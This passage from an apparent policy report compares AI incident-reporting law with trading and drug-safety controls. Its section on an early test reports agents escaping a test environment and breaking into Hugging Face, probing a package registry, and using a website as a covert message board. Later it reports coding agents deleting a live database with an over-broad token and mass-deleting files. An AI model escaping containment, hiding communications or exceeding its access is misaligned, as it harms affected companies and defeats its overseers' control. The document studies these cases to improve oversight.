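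The companies would have less time to report if an agent's mistake may have led to a death. Suppose an agent that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies. Its provider would have to report the incident as soon as it suspected a link between the ranking and the death, and within 10 days at most. The agent might handle thousands of calls in those 10 days, so the operator would need to stop relying on it within minutes.

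### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate the incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, so it may not use the 15-day reporting period to postpone a repair. But until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in any way that alters the system and may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

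Read literally, this rule restricts investigations but not repairs. The European Commission reads it more broadly and would apply it to any change that could hamper the authority's assessment. The factors it would consider include software updates and configuration changes to the components directly involved, changes to log files, and switching off monitoring tools. Nearly every repair changes a component involved in the incident, so the broader reading could restrict repairs too.

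On this reading, the recruitment provider would have to write to the authority on day 32 before turning off the career history score. It does not need the authority's permission, so a short message is enough. A careful provider would save a copy of the CV reader, the agent's instructions, its settings and its logs, send the message and then make the change. If the agent runs on the provider's own servers, this might take an hour.

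Preserving the system so that a fault can be reproduced is much harder if the agent runs on another company's model. The system's provider can't save a copy of that model, and the supplier may replace it the following week. Article 73(6) restricts only the provider of the high-risk system, so the authority may later be unable to reproduce the fault even though the provider did everything correctly.

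Even an hour is too long to wait when an agent does damage every second. Stopping the agent prevents further harm and, unlike a quick repair, leaves its program and settings as they were at the time of the incident. A provider that stops the agent first and repairs it later is therefore less likely to have to choose between protecting people and preserving evidence. Stopping may still erase the agent's temporary memory, so the provider also needs logs stored elsewhere.

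### General-purpose models and other laws

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since adopted their own laws.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, signatories must follow their first report with an update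 every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The deadline is 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), which also gives the two laws' starting dates. SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

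The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software, with or without AI. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. Article 14 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act may not cover an agent sold purely as an online service.

| Law or code | Who reports what | To whom | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
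|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories: serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under Article 55(1)(c) | 2 days for irreversible infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
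| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate public authority | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: critical safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24-hour early warning | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |

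New York allows about a fifth of California's usual reporting time, but a shorter deadline is not necessarily more protective, because it only helps if the incident has to be reported at all. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours because the warning can be brief and other companies may be open to the same attack that day. The AI Act could have required the same two steps, an early warning and then a fuller report, for every serious incident. Instead, it allows providers to send an incomplete report first but doesn't require one within 24 hours.

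The Commission can enforce the general-purpose AI duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. But she argues that companies still partly define for themselves what compliance and safety mean.

### An early test of these laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the AI Office. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that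 injures nobody may well not qualify.

OpenAI reported the incident in the EU, but even there its duty to do so was not certain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the EU's reporting rules may not reach the model that did most of the work in the breach. The Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to providers that place those models on the EU market, so they may not cover an unreleased model. The Code of Practice covers a model's whole lifecycle, but only for companies that sign it.

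OpenAI did not formally report two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). In one, independent security researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. In the other, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The definition allows that reading, since nobody has established that either case caused one of the listed harms.

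It also means that the company with the most to lose from a report decides whether one is due. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission would not have needed to ask for the number if it had received complete reports.

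### Near misses and slow harms

The Hugging Face case also had warning signs. According to Constantin, one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised a second alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the AI Office had known in May, it might have asked why the evaluation was still running. But Article 3(49) requires an actual harm, so an escape that has not yet hurt anyone is usually only a near miss.

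Some of the other rules cover certain near misses. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security incident can count as severe if it is capable of compromising important data or functions, even if it has not done so. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Signatories of the Code of Practice include data on near misses in their reports only if the near misses appear connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

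None of these laws generally requires a report when an agent tries to do something harmful and a person or a pre-set limit stops it. Suppose an agent at a water company tries to open the wrong valve 40 times in a month, and an operator cancels the command each time. The company may have no duty to report anything, even though another company using the same agent might have a less attentive operator. Good live intervention can therefore leave the authorities unaware of a fault, unless the provider collects records of each intervention and acts on them.

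Harms that build up slowly can also go unreported. For example, a credit-scoring agent with an error in its income data might slightly overstate every borrower's risk, so that each pays €30 a year too much in interest. With 100,000 borrowers, this comes to €3 million a year. But no borrower would have suffered a serious harm, and the agent would not have treated any group worse than another. Under the draft guidance, the test for property damage is whether the property can still serve its purpose, which hardly fits overpaid interest. The rule on widespread infringements doesn't help either, because in the European Commission's view such an infringement must also be a serious incident.

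The provider might still find this error through its own monitoring and correct it under Article 20. But unless the error also presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, no one would have to report it to an authority, and other lenders' agents could keep using the same faulty income data.

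## How much can a fast agent do before anyone stops or corrects it?

Fifteen days is a short time to report an agent that overcharges each borrower by a few euros a month, but far too long for one that is emptying a bank account. A simple calculation shows when a stop right prevents more harm than later correction.

### Harm as rate multiplied by time

The harm in one episode is the rate at which the agent causes harm, multiplied by the time until the episode ends. Total harm is the harm per episode multiplied by the number of episodes before the provider repairs the fault:

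total harm = harm per second × seconds per episode × episodes per day × days until repair

The right to stop an agent shortens each harmful episode, and corrective action reduces the number that follow. A limit set in advance caps the harm in each episode, however long it lasts.

Suppose the refund agent that starts paying the wrong customers when a retailer changes its database loses €1 a second, and ten such episodes begin each day across all the retailers that use it. If nobody intervenes, each episode lasts an hour, until a scheduled refresh corrects the customer records. An employee with a stop button ends it after ten minutes. The provider's repair takes effect at the end of day 15. Over a year, these invented figures give the following totals.

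| Available control | Episodes in a year | Harm per episode | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,650 | €3,600 | €13,140,000 |
| Stop right only | 3,650 | €600 | €2,190,000 |
| Correction only | 150 | €3,600 | €540,000 |
| Both | 150 | €600 | €90,000 |

Correction alone leaves about a quarter as much harm as stopping alone. The employees prevent five-sixths of the harm in each of the 3,650 episodes, but the repair prevents 3,500 of those episodes altogether.

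Whether stopping alone or correction alone does better depends on how long an episode lasts if nobody stops it. Stopping alone allows 3,650 × 600 seconds of harm in a year, and correction alone allows 150 times the length of an unstopped episode. The two are equal when that length is 14,600 seconds, or about four hours. Stopping alone does better if unstopped episodes last longer than this, for example because the agent runs all night.

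The break-even point depends only on how long a year is relative to the time before the repair, and how long an unstopped episode is relative to a stopped one. The harm rate and the number of episodes per day don't affect it, since they raise both totals in proportion. A year is about 24 times as long as the 15 days before the repair, so correction alone leads to less harm as long as an unstopped episode is less than about 24 times as long as a stopped one. With one-hour episodes, the provider could take up to 60 days to make the repair and still do better than the employees. The employees would have to react within two and a half minutes to do better than a 15-day repair.

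Fifteen days may be optimistic. It matches the longest deadline in Article 73, but that deadline is for reporting an incident, not repairing the system, and a rare fault may take much longer to detect. The two controls also affect each other, since the provider may learn of the fault only because an employee stopped the agent and complained.

The table does not include the cost of stopping the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. If the provider already repairs faults within 15 days, enabling every retailer to stop the agent within ten minutes saves another €450,000 a year. Among 100 retailers, that is €4,500 each, which would not pay for someone to watch the agent day and night but might justify training an employee who is already there.

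If the provider instead capped the losses in each episode at €100, the total would be €365,000 a year even if nobody ever stopped or repaired the agent. With the repair as well, it would be €15,000. The hard part is choosing a limit that blocks wrong refunds without also blocking legitimate returns on a busy day in January.

### A loss in the first second

Suppose that in the first second of the first episode, the agent also deletes a database worth €1 million that nobody can restore. Every total in the table rises by €1 million. The employee is ten minutes too late to prevent the loss, and the provider is 15 days too late. The €100 cap does not help either, because a deletion is not a payment. Someone would have had to block deletions in advance or keep a copy of the database out of the agent's reach.

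If every episode began with such a loss, a stop right would still prevent none of the losses, but a repair on day 15 would prevent 3,500 of them. Correction can therefore be very useful against instant, irreversible harm, though only for people the agent has not yet harmed.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and attached backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. It did this with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had been trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave it far more power than the task required. Railway's website delayed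 deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the command the agent used took effect immediately.

Railway eventually recovered the data and then applied the 48-hour delay to the command as well. Before that fix, on 13 April, another customer had lost live data in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported using the command to delete one of two storage volumes and picking the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The fix now protects all Railway customers, whether an agent or a person makes the mistake.

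The delay is a pre-set limit that also makes the other two kinds of control possible. Deletions used to finish before anyone could react, but now a person has two days to notice and cancel them. This works well for deletions because they can usually wait, but it would not work for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

Without such a delay, even a fast human reaction may not prevent large losses. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim, in a post since deleted, that the coding agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files in that time, or about 470 a second. If the claim is accurate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files, and ten minutes would have been too late to save any.

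Deployers partly control how much an agent does before anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 recorded incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. The same model doing the same task can therefore fail in different ways depending on how the deployer sets it up. For instance, a retailer could let its agent issue refunds continuously, or have it queue them for an hour first.

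### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets had to deal with fast software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US broker, spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but it took consequential actions faster than any supervisor could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

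The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was filled, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the program's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, a setting that should have activated the new software activated the old function on the eighth server instead. Without a working counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' original ones.

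The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $170,000 for each second of the episode, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get out of these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

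Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the old function by name. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

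The right to intervene was clearly not enough at Knight. The firm was free to disconnect its own program at any time, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so. Its technology team tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

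A pre-set limit that automatically blocked orders would probably have helped much more. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million might have stopped the program almost immediately. If a person had stopped it after ten minutes, Knight would still have lost about $100 million at the average rate of loss.

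Knight could also have learned from an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". The repair dealt with one fault but left a far more expensive one in place, so it did not end the harm as the model above assumes. The 2012 failure was a single episode, so no repair afterwards could have reduced its cost.

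The SEC acted in October 2013, more than 14 months later. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first time it had enforced its rule on brokers' access to the market. The rule already required automatic limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm met it. They had mostly checked that the existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if the order program itself failed.

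### How EU trading rules divide the work

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the EU's detailed rules for trading algorithms. It requires investment firms to have pre-set limits, live intervention and later review.

Before a firm starts using a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of markets it can reach. Each order must then pass automatic checks on its price and size. A further control switches the system off after the algorithm has repeated its strategy a number of times that the firm chooses in advance. The system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on.

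The algorithm then stays off if nobody reacts, as with a confirmation prompt. A firm may lose some business while it waits for the employee, but this is usually a much smaller problem than 4 million unwanted trades.

While the algorithm is trading, the responsible trader and an independent risk team must both monitor it, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000, and each minute staff then spent deciding what to do would have cost another $10 million. For faults like Knight's, alerts can therefore only supplement automatic limits. They are more useful for problems that build up over minutes or that can't be seen in any single order.

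The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This does not undo completed trades. To cancel only some orders, staff need to know where each one came from, so the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Knight's staff could not do this quickly. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, much as Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state.

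Every year, the firm must review its algorithms and controls, including whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must remedy any deficiencies. This annual review is the part of the rules that most resembles post-market monitoring. It gives firms time to look for the kind of weakness that Knight's reviews missed, but nobody expects it to limit the damage on the day of a failure.

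More recent guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, applies even more directly to Knight's case. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms to compare the running total of an algorithm's small orders with the size of the original order, so that the algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. It distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not override. A firm that buys an algorithm should also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying requirement for automatic limits is.

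### The same controls under pressure

A mistake at Citigroup's London broker in 2022 shows how such controls can work together and how they can fail. On 2 May, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructs the next 14 minutes.

Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order before it reached the market. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. As it began selling, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled everything after 14 minutes, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European stock indices fell sharply in those minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

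Pre-set limits held back most of the order, but a trader still had to cancel the rest. The trader had time partly because the algorithm was selling slowly. If it had put all the remaining orders on the market at once, cancelling after 14 minutes would probably have saved much less.

The warnings were much less effective. The trader received 711 of them in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines, and overrode all the soft ones. The employees covering for the usual monitoring team did not escalate the alerts they received. Only the trader acted in time, cancelling the order 20 minutes before a second team emailed those employees about the problem. The second team received no reply and followed up four hours later.

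A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped all $444 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. The FCA found that a similar desk in New York had had such a block since 2013. The London desk had a $2 billion limit on each individual share order, but this was too high to be of much use. Periodic reviews are meant to find gaps like these, and the FCA also faulted the firm for failing to review another limit that it had raised early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

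Limits are unusually easy to set in trading, because every order has a price and a size. Refunds are similar. A company would find it harder to write a limit that separates a harmful email from a useful one, or a wrong change to a patient's record from a correct one. But it could still limit how many emails an agent sends or how many records it changes in an hour, which would at least give people time to look at them.

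The AI Act sets no limits or alert times like those in trading law. ESMA confirms that an AI agent that trades shares is outside the Act's high-risk categories, but trading law requires the firm to set limits on the agent in advance, receive alerts within seconds and be able to cancel its outstanding orders. By contrast, the provider of a recruitment agent will not have to set any particular limit on how many applicants the agent can reject before someone checks.

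## What does drug safety monitoring show about control after release?

Knight Capital's losses built up within minutes, and its staff noticed almost immediately that something was wrong. A harmful medicine may injure one patient in several thousand, months after the first dose, and the patient's doctor often can't tell whether the medicine was the cause. Regulators therefore rely on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval to find and act on harmful effects. Many countries have done this since the 1960s, and researchers have measured how much it misses and how long it takes.

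### Why trials miss harms

A company has to test a new medicine in clinical trials before a regulator approves it for sale. Most of the main trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. A larger trial would be more likely to detect rare harms, but no six-month trial can reveal a harm that appears after 18 months. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and frail people who take several other medicines, although doctors may later prescribe the drug to them.

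### From one doctor's report to a withdrawal

Suppose a patient develops jaundice, a sign of liver damage, two months after starting a new arthritis drug, and her doctor tells her to stop taking it. Stopping the drug is the closest thing in medicine to live intervention. It protects her, but everyone else keeps taking the drug. It also produces evidence, because if she recovers, the drug is more likely to have been the cause.

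The doctor can report the case to the national medicines authority or to the company. In the EU, the patient can too, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in *Implementation of the pharmacovigilance legislation*. All these reports go into a single database, EudraVigilance, according to Bahri (2025) in *Pharmacovigilance*.

In the EU, a drug company must report a serious suspected reaction within 15 days of learning of it, and a non-serious one within 90. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, also sets a 15-day deadline for serious reactions that the drug's label does not yet list. Article 73 of the AI Act has the same usual deadline, but drug companies must report on much less evidence. An identifiable patient and reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction are enough, and the company doesn't have to work out first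 whether the drug was responsible.

Companies must also review all their data at regular intervals. The EU's default is a safety report every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In the US, companies report every three months for three years and then annually. These reviews can reveal problems that no single case would, such as a known side effect being more common than the trials suggested.

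Regulators and companies search the databases for safety signals, which are patterns suggesting that a product may cause harm. An EMA committee of safety experts evaluates signals from EudraVigilance and may recommend action, according to EMA's *Pharmacovigilance* overview.

The action is usually a change to the label, such as a lower maximum dose or a warning against giving the drug to people with liver disease. The FDA's most prominent warning is the boxed warning, printed in a black frame at the top of the prescribing information. In an emergency, a company in the EU can restrict a drug's use by notifying the authorities, and the restriction stands unless they object within 24 hours. A national authority can also suspend a medicine in its own country immediately and explain the decision to the other member states by the next working day.

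If the evidence is unclear, a regulator can require more research. Of 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 had at least one such requirement from the start, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. By contrast, providers under Article 72 of the AI Act largely decide for themselves what to study.

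Regulators can suspend or revoke an approval altogether, although companies often withdraw a drug themselves once they expect this.

### A worked signal

A database of reports does not show how many people took a drug without any trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the drug causes harm. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, got around this by comparing reports with other reports. Their proportional reporting ratio (PRR) measures whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug:

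PRR = [A / (A + B)] ÷ [C / (C + D)]

A is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and B is the number of all other reports about the drug. C and D are the same two numbers for all other drugs in the database combined.

Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug, of which 20 concern liver failure, and 50,000 reports about other drugs, of which 100 concern liver failure. Then:

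PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 50,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

Liver failure's share of reports is ten times as large for this drug as for the others. EMA's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) counts a result as a statistical signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is above 2 and chi-squared is above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what one would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 135, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 6.2 to 16.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. EMA has since adopted a measure similar to the ratio, the reporting odds ratio, which would be 10.2 here.

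None of this proves that the drug damages livers, let alone that it makes liver failure ten times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 cases occurred among 20,000 patients or 2 million. A newspaper story about one case may have prompted other doctors to report theirs, or two people may have reported the same patient. Doctors may also prescribe this drug mainly to people whose livers are already weak, because the alternatives are worse for them. An expert has to read the cases and often needs a separate study to rule out these explanations.

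Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in the UK's database and found 481 signals in reports from 1996 to 1998. Known reactions accounted for 70% of the signals, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. This is a useful reduction, but it still leaves many possible harms for people to investigate.

The ratio can also hide a real problem. If another drug well known for causing liver failure adds 1,000 liver failure reports to the comparison group, liver failure's share of that group's reports rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%. The arthritis drug's ratio then falls from 10 to 0.9, although nothing about the drug has changed. EMA calls this masking and warns that the absence of a signal does not rule out a link.

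### Most reactions go unreported

Report-based monitoring also depends on people sending reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions, for instance by going through hospital records. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

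If doctors report 6% of cases, about 50 patients on average must suffer a reaction before the database contains the three reports that a signal requires. Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if doctors leave out the same proportion of every kind of report, because both shares stay the same. But it still delays the signal, and in practice doctors are more likely to report some reactions than others.

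Even serious reactions mostly go unreported. In the studies of general practice, under-reporting was lower for more serious reactions, at 80%, but in hospitals it was still 95%. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. In an extreme example from Canada, toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off, occurred 674 times over six years. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of these cases.

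Many of these figures predate online forms and direct reports from patients, so reporting may have improved. But *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* describes under-reporting as a persistent problem. Doctors forget, lack time, don't know how to report or aren't sure the drug was responsible.

### How long correction takes

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, which affected 71 of the products, or 32%. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

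Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases, the FDA gave doctors and patients new safety information about a product and left it on the market. This makes sense for medicines, because a drug that is dangerous for some patients may be the best treatment for others. But the correction often works only if a doctor reads the new warning and acts on it.

The 32% counts drugs for which monitoring found a problem. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, because nobody knows how many harms were missed. Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence for serious diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them, a median of 2.2 years after approval.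 That count includes ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so it can't be compared with the 32%. Still, quicker approval seems likely to leave more problems for monitoring to find.

Withdrawing a drug is the most serious correction. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed withdrawals worldwide from 1953 to 2013. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. In the refund agent calculation, the provider repaired the fault on day 15. A repair that took three years would have prevented none of that year's losses.

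These medians cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, and an early report may have been too weak to justify action. In 71% of withdrawals, the best available evidence was case reports. Doctors may also have largely stopped prescribing a drug before its withdrawal. From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, but this may overstate progress because newer drugs had less time to show long delays before the study ended.

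Over the decades, the first reports of harm appeared sooner after a drug's launch. But drugs with earlier reports were not withdrawn any faster once harm had been reported, which may be the most relevant finding for AI. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had difficulty judging what had caused the harm and enforced their decisions inconsistently.

Corrections also spread unevenly. Of the 462 drugs, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in just one country. African countries withdrew significantly fewer drugs than countries elsewhere, and often acted later than European and North American countries. A patient's protection therefore depended partly on where she lived.

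### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller from the US company Merck, shows how such a delay can happen. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The following year, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The drug's US label included information about the heart risk from April 2002, and sales continued.

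In September 2004, another trial answered the question while studying something else. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, and this time compared it with a placebo. Among about 2,600 people, those on Vioxx had roughly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, a difference that emerged after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, about a week after learning the result. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US.

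Reports from individual doctors were of little use here. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old who has just started a new drug is much more likely to prompt a report. An AI agent can likewise cause obvious harm, such as a deleted database, or harm that is hard to spot, such as an unfair rejection that looks like the many fair ones.

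Merck acted within days of accepting that the drug was harmful. By then, more than four years had passed since the first worrying trial, most of them spent disagreeing over what the evidence meant.

### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

The Vioxx case helped persuade the US Congress to order a more active monitoring system in 2007. The system, Sentinel, uses the records of health insurers and hospital groups covering many millions of people. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends the same computer program to each organisation, which runs it on its own records and sends back summary results without sharing patients' files. The EU has a similar network called DARWIN EU, which Bahri lists among the sources of evidence that EMA can use.

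These records include people who took a drug and came to no harm, so the FDA can calculate how often harm occurs. In 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug to prevent blood clots, and doctors soon sent in many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA checked using Sentinel's pilot system and found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the standard drug since the 1950s. Doctors had probably been more willing to report bleeding from an unfamiliar drug than from one whose risks they had known for decades.

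The FDA revisited the question in 2014 with a larger study of more than 134,000 older patients. It found that dabigatran led to fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Even with good data, the result depends on which patients and which harms the researchers compare. Insurance records also omit important facts, such as whether a patient smokes.

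More recent work also uses AI to search electronic health records for signals of possible harm. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* cautions that such methods do not replace reports from clinicians, because many signals still begin when a clinician decides that something odd is worth reporting.

### Where AI agents are easier to monitor than drugs

Much of this would be easier with AI agents. All copies of the recruitment agent with the faulty CV reader share one design, so the same fault affects every employer that uses it. Patients differ in their genes, illnesses and other medicines, which is partly why it takes so many of them to show that a drug caused the harm. An engineer can also run the agent again on the same CV with the career break removed, whereas a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have fared over the same month without the drug.

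Logs can be far more complete than doctors' reports. A provider that records every decision knows how many applicants the agent accepted as well as how many it rejected, so it can compare the actual rejection rates of people with and without career breaks instead of relying on a substitute such as the PRR. If employers hold the records, the provider could follow Sentinel's model and ask each employer to run the same comparison and return only the totals. Both methods work only for harms that leave some trace in the logs.

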